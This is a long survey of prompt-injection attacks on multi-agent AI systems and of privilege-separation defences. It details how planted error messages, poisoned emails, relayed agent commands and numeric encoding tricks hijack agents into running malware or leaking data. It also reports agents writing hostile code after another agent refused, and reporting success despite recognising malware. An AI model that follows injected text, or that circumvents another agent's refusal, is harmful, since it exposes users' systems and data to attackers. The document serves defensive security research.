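Later attacks don't need exact copying. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that uses the reports agents send one another about whether a step worked. The attacker plants a false error message in a file or on a web page, saying that the content can be opened only by running it as a program. The agent that reads files reports this error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator is meant to work around errors, so it tells the agent that runs code to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the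 computer. Summarising the report is unlikely to remove the attack, because a good summary of a failed step would mention the error.

Triedman and colleagues tested three popular multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) at close to their default settings. Malicious web pages caused them to run hostile code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models from OpenAI and Google. Older styles of prompt injection almost never worked. When a user asked directly for the malicious action, systems using GPT-4o never carried it out and refused outright 72% of the time. When the request arrived through a web page and a chain of agents, the systems ran the hostile code in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator.

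A refusal by one agent did not always stop the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The agent that reads files then wrote one, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code. The systems could also come across attacks unprompted. After reading a harmless file, one system explored the rest of the folder, found a hostile file and ran it.

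The comparison with older injections is weaker evidence than it looks, because Triedman and colleagues tried three ready-made templates that were not designed for these systems. A better attack aimed at a single agent might also have worked. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less likely to run a file when an error message contains an instruction to do so. But an orchestrator still has to respond to errors, so an attacker who can write plausible error messages has a way to influence what it does next.

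### Requests from another agent

Some researchers argue that models are more willing to obey another agent than a person. In 2025, *The Dark Side of LLMs* tested three ways of getting 18 models to install malware. Seventeen installed it when a user asked directly, 15 when a single agent read the request in a poisoned document, and all 18 when one agent read the document and passed the command to another that could run it.

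The finding that 100% of models obey other agents is less dramatic than it might sound, because only three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, had resisted either of the other attacks. The researchers also counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 tries. A more informative comparison uses the most effective wording of each attack, which worked 78% of the time when a single agent read the document and every time when one agent passed the command to another.

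The researchers attribute the difference to trust between agents, but their experiment can't separate this from two other explanations. Their second agent had instructions to carry out whatever the first agent sent, and it received the command without the urgent, suspicious wording that surrounded it in the document. Either of these could make a model more compliant, whether or not it trusts other agents more than people. All three explanations lead to the same vulnerability.

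Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that moving from one agent to several could reverse which model looked safer. They hid an attack in one email among thousands of public emails from Enron staff, and worded it so that a search for a common topic would find it. When a user asked a routine question, the attack tried to make the system run a program that stole the keys for logging in to other computers. With a single agent, GPT-4o ran the program in 2% to 4% of trials and the smaller GPT-4o-mini ran it in 22% to 26%. With several agents, GPT-4o ran it in 72% to 80% of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 36% to 42%.

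Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code saw only a program from a trusted teammate, without the email or the user's question, so it had little reason to object. They attribute GPT-4o-mini's lower rate in the multi-agent system to its less reliable instruction-following. However, they rewrote the attack for the multi-agent system using a template from earlier research on such systems, so part of the increase may come from a better attack.

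Other comparisons point in different directions, and none of them changes only the number of agents.

| Test | Attack success with one agent | Attack success with several agents | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2–4% | 72–80% | The attack text |
| Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 22–26% | 36–42% | The attack text |
| Naik and colleagues, GPT-4.1, largest database | 0.6% | 1.8% | The attacker's goal: copying data to a public table or emailing it |
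| *Trident*, GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 36.7% | Each expert could change only its own resources |

Attacks succeeded less often with several agents only in *Trident*, where the developers also divided the permissions. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, an attacker who controlled the email-reading agent could still get code to run by asking for it. Since the attacks also differed, we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to permissions. The table does suggest that an agent's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

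### Commercial products

Security researchers have found the same pattern in products that companies use. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* (Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks, April 2026) describes tests of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud. The researchers used a demonstration app for managing home energy, in which a supervisor agent passes requests to three specialists. Their attacker was a legitimate user of the app's chat window, and they left Bedrock's optional protections off.

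The attacker first worked out how the app routed requests and what each specialist did. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal this, but it gave general descriptions when the attacker asked indirectly. The attacker then had the supervisor pass a message to the solar panel specialist. That agent had a tool for opening support tickets, intended only for solar panel problems the agent could not solve. The agent used it to open a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker, and according to the logs, the tool received the attacker's exact words. The attacker had to tell the supervisor not to paraphrase the message, which suggests that paraphrasing would otherwise have been an obstacle.

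Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and switching on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped every attack Unit 42 reported. Developers using Bedrock should therefore switch it on. But the researchers had written these attacks for an unprotected system, so the result is weak evidence that the guardrail would stop an attacker who tries to evade it.

A second Amazon case shows that an attacker who compromises one agent can sometimes reach the rest without tricking them. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises research by Zenity Labs on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running companies' agents. The researchers injected instructions into one publicly accessible agent and got it to reveal its temporary cloud credentials. The platform's default permissions let anyone with those credentials read, change and delete every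 other agent in the same account and region. An attacker could read private conversations, download the agents' code and alter their long-term memory. Because the shared permissions gave direct access to the other agents, every probability in the chain after the first was 1.

The ServiceNow case is closer to the office system that Naik and colleagues built. ServiceNow sells software for running companies' help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist agents can handle support tickets. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security for business software, tested the agents using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He created a ticket with instructions in the description. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a more powerful agent that could read and change records.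 The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own, where he could read them. In other tests, he got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout the tests.

The attack relied on default settings. Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each could find and call on the others. By default, they also ran with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, regardless of who had written the text they were reading. This contradicts the rule of thumb that an agent's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the text.

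ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since on 19 November 2025 it announced a product for detecting and blocking such attacks on ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025). AppOmni gave no success rate for the attack, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

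AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve powerful actions and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. Separate teams would have prevented the agent that categorised tickets from calling on the one that changed records. An attacker who took over the categorising agent could still use anything the agents on its team could do.

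## How can agents be separated so that hostile text never gives orders?

In most of the attacks described so far, hostile text reached a model that could act on it, either directly or through another agent's report. A designer can prevent this by never letting the agent that chooses actions read outside text, or anything a model wrote after reading such text. This protection doesn't depend on any model detecting an attack.

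### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) introduced the first such design. It splits an assistant into two language models with ordinary software between them. The privileged agent takes requests from the user and can use tools. The quarantined agent reads emails, web pages and other outside text but has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The software between them, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and stores the results as opaque variables, which the privileged agent can pass on by name but cannot read.

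Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged agent.
2. The privileged agent replies with an instruction to fetch the latest email and store it as VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged agent asks for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends it to the quarantined agent, and stores the summary as VAR2. It tells the privileged agent only that the summary is ready.
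6. The privileged agent tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

If the email contains an instruction to empty the inbox, the quarantined agent may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged agent may well have that tool, but it has received only the user's request and two variable names. In the earlier diagram, the designer has removed the arrow from the agent that reads the email to the agent that acts.

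Willison lets the privileged agent see the quarantined agent's answer in only one case, when the answer is a choice from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list. The shop's restricted handoff worked this way. Any other text from the quarantined agent has to stay hidden from the privileged agent, even if it has passed through several models, because each of them could repeat the attack.

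Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection would fail if developers later added even one feature that shows outside text to the privileged agent.

### CaMeL and the attacker's address

Opaque variables stop hostile text from choosing an action, but the text can still supply details such as the recipient. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined agent return a different address. The privileged agent then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong address, which it never sees.

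Their alternative, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a check on where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism of his design and explained the new one. From the user's request alone, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

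```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
title = ask_quarantined("document Bob wanted", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program. When a line requires understanding text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of the stated type, such as an email address. The interpreter also records where each value came from. Here, the address and the title both came from the notes, so the notes also influenced which document the program fetched.

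Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy for sending email might allow any recipient the user already trusts and require the user's approval for anyone else. The attacker's address is a valid email address, but it came from the notes and isn't on the trusted list, so the interpreter stops and asks the user to approve the email. The records can also list who may read a piece of data, so a policy can block a confidential file from being sent to someone without access to it.

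The program and the policies protect against different attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the program's protection control-flow integrity, an older term from software security. Data from outside can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. Without policies, CaMeL has only this protection, and Bob's document would still go to the attacker. Control-flow integrity also applies within a single agent, and can fail when one CaMeL agent writes instructions for another.

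The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing the program, so a small model on the user's computer could do it, and the company that runs the large model would never see the user's mail. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users have to answer the requests for approval.

### How CaMeL performed in tests

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking, and plants attacks in the data that tools return. They wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test in all four environments for *Twin Agent*. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) repeated it in the banking environment for *The LLMbda Calculus*, with CaMeL's policies switched off and then on.

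| Test | Policies | Legitimate tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default settings | 30.9% (61.9% with no defence) | 0.0% (41.5% with no defence) |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 runs |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 runs |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 runs |
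| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 runs |

Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL three attempts at each program instead of the usual ten, to save computing time. They give the original paper's figure as about 35%, so the extra attempts seem to make little difference. The banking percentages are rough because they come from only 16 tasks, each run three times.

The security results are good, partly because many of the attacks were easy to stop. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for that task would not normally contain. For example, an injection that tries to send money cannot work when the user has asked for a summary of recent transactions, because no line of the program sends money. Even with the policies off, all but 2 of 340 runs of these attacks failed. The policies matter more for the other 47 pairings,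 where the program may already contain everything the attack needs. Recent models also resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without help. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 with no added defence followed only 0.2% of 935 injected instructions. The main reason to use CaMeL with such a model is to protect against attacks nobody has written yet, and this benchmark can't measure that protection.

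The loss of utility comes largely from the policies. Many ordinary banking tasks require passing outside data to a powerful tool. For example, a user may ask the assistant to pay a bill that contains the account number. A policy that blocks untrusted account numbers would block this payment. A real user could approve it, so the drop from about 70% to 37.5% partly reflects how often CaMeL would have to interrupt users to ask for approval.

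Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks secret and untrusted data. Suppose a program starts with a public note that an account is rich, and changes the note only if the secret balance is low. CaMeL marks the note as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the note stays unchanged and public, but anyone who reads it still learns something about the balance. The loop that retries a failed program can leak secrets too, because it runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest. CaMeL also treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text.

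An attacker can't write the program, so they could use the first hole only if the privileged model happened to produce a program of that shape. The last hole seems easier to hit by accident, since programs routinely insert values into text. In either case, the guarantee holds only if the interpreter tracks every value correctly, and CaMeL's developers have not proved that it does.

Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and proved this for it, with a computer checking the proofs. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. It did better than CaMeL partly because its privileged model can declare, before any outside text arrives, that the task may use a particular untrusted value. Such a declaration weakens the protection. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and in both the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment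 it described.

### Six patterns and what they leave to an attacker

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the Dual LLM pattern and a general form of CaMeL. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper applies the designs to ten imagined products, from a booking assistant to a medical chatbot, and analyses the attacks on each without running them.

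| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The agent turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a different action from the list, if they can influence the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
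| Map-reduce | A separate worker reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about their own document |
| Dual LLM | The privileged agent handles outside text only as opaque variables | Change what the variables contain |
| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a program before reading outside text, as in CaMeL | Change the values in the program, where no policy prevents it |
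| Context-minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the agent writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database search |

Context-minimisation is the only one of these designs that guards mainly against instructions from the user. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to offer a huge discount. If the agent first turns the message into a database query, and the software then removes the message from the agent's context, the instruction is gone by the time the agent writes the quote.

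Suppose a user tells a **plan-then-execute** assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and then sending one email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar invitation can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the plan already fixed the number of emails and the address, but it can still change what the email says.

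The protection weakens as the plan leaves more undecided. If the user asks the assistant to reply to an attacker's message, the plan has to let it search the user's mail and write to the attacker. Instructions hidden in the message could then make the assistant search for something confidential and include it in the reply, encoded in invisible characters. A plan to tidy up files might contain only a search command and a move command, but these are enough to find sensitive documents and put them on a public network drive. Committing to a short list of tools therefore helps much less than also committing to their targets, which many tasks don't allow. For example, "Tell my regular collaborators I'm on holiday" requires an unknown number of emails to people the assistant hasn't yet identified.

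The **map-reduce** pattern suits jobs in which many documents need the same treatment. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user wants an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A single agent that read every file could encounter instructions in one of them to collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate worker reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still take over its own worker, but that worker has no tools, sees no other file, and can return only yes or no. The attacker can get a file wrongly counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a convincing fake.

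The second stage needs as much care as the first. If the agent that writes the email opens the matching files to describe them, the hostile text reaches an agent that can send email. Even a list of file names could carry instructions, since an attacker may have chosen the names. It is safer for ordinary software to number the files and attach the ones marked "yes" without any model reading them again.

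How far a few hostile documents can shift the result depends on how the software combines the workers' answers. Suppose an attacker wrote *k* of *n* product reviews, and each worker returns a rating from 1 to 5. The attacker can move the average by at most 4*k*/*n*, so five hostile reviews in a hundred can shift it by at most 0.2. A shortlist is easier to manipulate. If the workers score job applications and the software keeps the ten highest, an applicant can take a place with a CV that makes its worker return a perfect score, though it can't lower anyone else's score. If the software adds up invoices, a single false one can raise the total by any amount unless the software sets a limit.

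Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could often get the same result openly, by writing a glowing review or an impressive CV. This is mostly right, but a recruiter who can question a visible claim of 20 years' experience might not see an instruction in white type on a white page, which may earn the same score.

Map-reduce also can't handle jobs that depend on reading documents together, such as finding two contracts that contradict each other. Some comparisons are possible if the workers extract the right facts. For example, the privileged agent can write a sentence explaining why one candidate is better than another and leave gaps in it. Software can then fill them by subtracting one candidate's years of experience from the other's, though a hostile CV could still supply a false number.

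### IsolateGPT: separating applications

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates models by who made the software they run, whereas the designs so far separate them by what they read. It addresses assistants that let users install apps from many developers, some of them dishonest. If all the apps share one context window, a ride-hailing app can instruct the model to add $10 to a rival's fares.

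IsolateGPT gives each app its own model and memory, in a compartment called a spoke. All communication between spokes goes through a central hub, such as when the email app needs a file from the cloud storage app. The parts that pass messages are ordinary software, so they don't follow instructions contained in a message.

1. The email spoke tells the hub what kind of help it needs.
2. The hub sends back the format for the request and for the reply.
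3. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub asks the user for permission to pass it on.
4. The storage spoke checks the format, finds the file and returns it through the hub, again with the user's permission.

The hub also makes a plan from the user's request before any app runs. If a spoke asks for help from an app outside this plan, the permission request includes a warning. Software can check simple values such as dates and whole numbers, but free text can still contain instructions, so the user has to judge it.

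Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4, and 20.2% succeeded against a version with no isolation. With isolation, 7.6% of the attacks led to a permission request that the user would have to refuse, and every one of those requests carried a warning. The tests had no real users, so they did not measure how often people would refuse. The two versions did equally well on ordinary tasks, and the isolated one took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of requests.

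Even with this isolation, a hostile email can take over the email app and everything it can do on its own. Wu and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. IsolateGPT limits how far an attack spreads, whereas the Dual LLM pattern is meant to keep the attack from reaching the tools at all. A developer could combine them by giving the email app two models instead of one.

### What hostile text can still do

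None of these designs ensures that outside data is true. Choi and colleagues tested attacks that give no orders and only make false information look reliable. In one, a user tells a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has posted. A stranger posts a comment formatted so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by the maintainer. The agent then does what the user asked, but with the stranger's command. It asks for approval first, but tells the user that the maintainer wrote the fix, so the user has little reason to refuse.

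GPT-5.2, which had ignored almost every injected instruction, fell for 49.1% of 108 attacks of this kind. IsolateGPT reduced the rate only to 40.7%. CaMeL without policies reduced it to 25.0%, because the quarantined model still extracted the wrong values. Adding the normal policies lowered it only slightly further, to 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that lost the record of where the quarantined model's extracted values came from, so the policies treated those values as trusted. No attack succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the program's decisions, but the agent completed only 36.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

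An attacker can also choose among branches already in the plan. If a program phones the user about urgent emails and files the rest, the sender decides whether the phone rings. This is usually a nuisance at worst, but Garby and colleagues found a much more serious case when testing CaMeL. A user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that went through the file line by line, with a branch for every available tool. The program followed its plan, but the plan let whoever wrote the file call any tool. Attacks succeeded in two runs with the policies off.

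Hostile text can also get around the separation through the user. In the email example, the controller shows the user a summary that an attacker may have written. Willison warns that the summary could leak private data through a link or an image. The controller can prevent this by allowing only approved addresses, but it cannot easily stop an attacker from using the summary to persuade the user to copy a block of scrambled text into a website. If the user pastes hostile text into a request, the privileged agent reads it as the user's own words.

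### When the next step depends on the text

Strict separation works when the user's request contains enough information to choose the actions. It fails when that information is in the untrusted text. Hu and colleagues write an ordinary agent's next action as

*A* = π(*T*, *U*, *I*),

where π is the model's way of choosing, *T* is the trusted information, *U* is the untrusted text and *I* is the history of the task so far. Under strict separation, the privileged agent chooses with *U* left out:

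*A* = π(*T*, ∅, *I*).

Two bug reports about the same program may need different repairs. If the privileged agent can't read either report, it has the same information in both cases, so even a better model would have no basis for choosing different repairs.

Hu and colleagues tested separating agents on 232 real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. To each bug report, they added instructions telling the agent to delete a file or write a secret code into a new file. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. With strict separation, no attack worked, but the agent fixed none of the bugs.

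The 97.0% contrasts sharply with AgentDojo, where the same model had followed only 0.2% of the injected instructions. This is probably because a bug report is supposed to tell the agent what to change, so an extra request doesn't look out of place. If so, models are easiest to hijack in the jobs where strict separation is least usable.

A plan made in advance can deal with some of this dependence. If the user says to pay an invoice only when it is overdue, the program can include both outcomes. Nobody can list all the branches beforehand for repairing software, because the agent has to read the code, run it, see what fails and revise its approach. Answering questions from a database also gets harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that writes a query and lets ordinary code process the results, so that hostile records never reach a model. The agent can then no longer check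 whether the results answer the question.

A user who tells an agent to do whatever a file says lets the file's author give the agent orders. Provenance records can't then be used to distinguish a genuine payment request in the file from one an attacker put there, and CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. The bug-fixing agent doesn't need to take orders from the bug report, but it does need to learn what is wrong with the program, so some of the report's content must reach the agent that edits the code.

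## How much information can safely pass from the exposed agent to the one with power?

The quarantined agent can pass the necessary facts from a bug report to the agent that edits the code in a restricted handoff. Some researchers restrict the handoff's form to numbers and fixed choices, while others restrict its length to a short line of text. Both let agents do work that strict separation rules out, but only restricting the form comes close to a guarantee against injected commands.

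### Measuring a handoff in bits

A handoff is a channel, and its capacity depends on how many different messages it can carry. If it can take *M* different values, its capacity is

*C* = log₂ *M* bits.

A yes-or-no answer can carry 1 bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. If a scheduling assistant can pass on meeting times from a week with nine one-hour slots a day, there are 63 possible slots, so one slot carries about 6 bits. Text can carry far more, because each character can be any of the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, including the space.

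| Handoff | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One calendar slot | 63 | 6 bits |
| An ordered list of five slots | 63⁵, or about 992 million | 30 bits |
| 100 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 bits |

The channel's capacity limits how many different messages a compromised quarantined agent can send the privileged agent, but not how much harm each message can do. Even one bit is too much if "yes" releases a payment. A command to delete a file can fit in about ten characters, or 66 bits, while some handoffs that contain no commands are much larger.

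Numbers can also carry text if nobody limits them. Computers store each letter as a number, so a captured agent could send a list of 100 small numbers that spells out an instruction. It could also send one 300-digit number that encodes 100 letters, using three digits for each. The privileged agent would still have to decode the numbers and obey the instruction, but language models can do this kind of decoding. Ordinary software can prevent the attack by checking that each number is within the expected range and that the list is short.

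A fixed format gives little protection if one of its fields accepts any text. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) divided an email assistant into two agents. One read the mail and filled in a form with the sender, the subject, a summary and a list of things to do. The other could send email and saw only the form. They tried 649 attacks that had all worked on a single agent using GPT-5 mini. None worked on the divided system, but injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. In those cases, the attack failed only because the second agent didn't act on what it read. An attacker who knew about the form could write text designed to survive summarisation, and Cheng and Tsao did not test such attacks.

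### Numbers and fixed choices only

Jacob and colleagues ban free text from the handoff altogether. Their design, type-directed privilege separation, takes its name from the programming term for the kind of value something can be, such as a whole number or a piece of text. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only four types of value:

- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- yes-or-no values
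- choices from a list that the developer wrote and vetted beforehand

The quarantined model can combine these values and send short lists of them. It can also store text in opaque variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern. The model provider's software restricts the quarantined model to output that fits the required format. Jacob and colleagues limit list length to prevent the decoding trick, but their general rule allows numbers of any size, so developers should add a range check.

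They tested the design on three agents whose jobs require information from untrusted text.

The **shopping agent** looks for a product that matches a user's request on a simulated site with about 1.2 million products. Attackers can write reviews, and in the test a hostile review told the agent to leave the right product's page. In the defended version, the quarantined agent scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and again for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. If the quarantined agent scores each review separately and attackers write fewer than half of them, each median stays within the range of the honest scores.

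The **calendar agent** arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be trying to steal private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined agent reads the emails and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from the 63 slots. It puts the meeting description in an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the times with the user's calendar and either accepts one or proposes others. A separate agent, which never sees the other person's emails, writes the reply.

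This design can still expose the privileged agent to hostile text through the calendar. When the agent adds a meeting, the software fills in the description, which the other person may have written. The agent will read the calendar again when it arranges the next meeting, so the software has to hide the description from it then too.

### The bug-fixing handoff

The bug-fixing agent needs a much more detailed handoff because the quarantined agent has to indicate where the problem is without using its own words.

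1. The quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores its own copy of the code and fills in the handoff.
2. A planner agent receives the handoff and a clean copy of the code. It writes three possible repair plans in plain English.
3. A judge model, which has also seen the bug report, compares the plans in pairs. It returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and repairs a fresh copy of the code.

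The planner can write freely because it never sees the bug report's text. The judge has seen that text, so it is only allowed to pick one of three plans, which conveys less than 2 bits of information.

| Part of the handoff | What the quarantined agent can send |
|---|---|
| Kind of bug | One of 52 categories, such as a race condition or an infinite loop |
| Size of the repair | Small and local, spread over several places, or complex |
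| File, for each suspicious stretch of code | A number from a list of the project's files |
| Role, for each stretch | One of eight, such as code that probably contains the bug or a test that covers it |
| Position, for each stretch | The first and last line numbers |

The handoff identifies files by number because a file name is text, and a captured agent could create a file whose name is an instruction and pass that name on. The software numbers the files before the quarantined agent starts and converts the numbers back into names afterwards.

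This handoff can carry a lot of information. In a project with 4,096 files of 1,000 lines each, identifying each stretch of code takes about 35 bits: 12 for the file, 3 for the role and 20 for the two line numbers. A handoff with 19 stretches could therefore carry slightly more information than 100 characters of free text. But an attacker could use it only to point at existing code and choose labels from the developer's lists. The protection depends on the project's files being trustworthy, because an attacker could direct the privileged agent to a file that already contained planted instructions.

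| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no measurable utility. The shopping agent succeeded on three more requests out of 500 and the calendar agent on one more meeting out of 100, but these gains are probably due to chance. These jobs suit the design because most of what the privileged agent needs fits in a few scores or times.

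The bug-fixing agent repaired about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of natural-language details in real bug reports, which often matter for the repair. A report might explain what the program should have done, which line numbers and categories cannot express. They argue that a 45% repair rate is still useful, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, fixed 48% of the bugs in the wider benchmark with no defence. They expect better models to raise the figure.

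Designing the handoff also takes work. Jacob and colleagues tested extensively on a separate set of 52 bugs before settling on the bug-fixing format, and a developer would have to design a new format for each new kind of job. They suggest automating this step in future.

### Labels and low-capacity answers in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) suggested a similar exception to strict separation as part of FIDES, a larger system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels each piece of data to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. For example, if Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. As in CaMeL, ordinary software checks each tool call against a policy.

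The agent in FIDES chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL's privileged agent writes a whole program in advance. When a tool returns data less trustworthy than what the agent has already seen, FIDES hides that data in a variable and shows the agent the rest. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden data or read it directly. If it reads the data directly, FIDES treats all its later actions as untrusted, and the policies may block its more powerful tools.

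Costa and colleagues propose relaxing this rule for answers that carry little information. In their example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar.

1. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no.
2. The privileged agent reads only that answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting's details in an opaque variable.
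4. The privileged agent passes the variable to the calendar tool.

A strict policy would block the last step, because the agent has read an answer that came from untrusted emails. A policy that accounted for capacity could allow it, because the emails could influence the agent's decision by only 1 bit. An attacker could still add a false meeting with any description.

The exception limits the information in each answer but not the total across answers. Under FIDES's rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers together still have a yes-or-no label. An agent that has read 100 of these answers therefore has the same label as one that has read a single answer, even though an attacker may have sent it 100 bits. A policy based on capacity would also need to count the answers.

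Costa and colleagues did not test enforced answer formats on AgentDojo because most of its tasks didn't need them. The results therefore cover the labels and policies, but not this exception. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policies off and to none with them on, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Protection again reduced utility. With its policies on, FIDES completed 59.0% of office tasks, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary agent, and 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the hidden variables better and raised utility on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

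Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers using Agent Framework. Everything its quarantined model produces keeps an untrusted label. The software also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label its source, so one omission can let hostile text through. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes this and related prototypes, still lists extracting restricted answers from untrusted data as a future direction. So far, Jacob and colleagues provide the better evidence for low-capacity handoffs.

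### Short hints in free text

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed Twin Agent, which allows free text but keeps it very short. They avoided fixed formats partly because those lose so much of a bug report. The design borrows from video compression, where a program can save space by storing only the difference between a frame and its prediction of that frame. Similarly, the quarantined agent, called the Explore Agent, tries to send only information that the privileged agent, called the Safe Agent, doesn't already have.

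When fixing a bug, the two agents repeat these steps:

1. The Explore Agent reads the bug report and everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
2. It decides what it would do next, and whether the Safe Agent has enough information to make the same choice.
3. If the Safe Agent needs more, the Explore Agent sends a hint of at most 100 characters, which should contain only facts from the report. Otherwise it sends nothing.
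4. A separate model checks the hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection.
5. The Safe Agent, whose instructions warn it that hints are untrusted, chooses a command and runs it. Both agents see the result.

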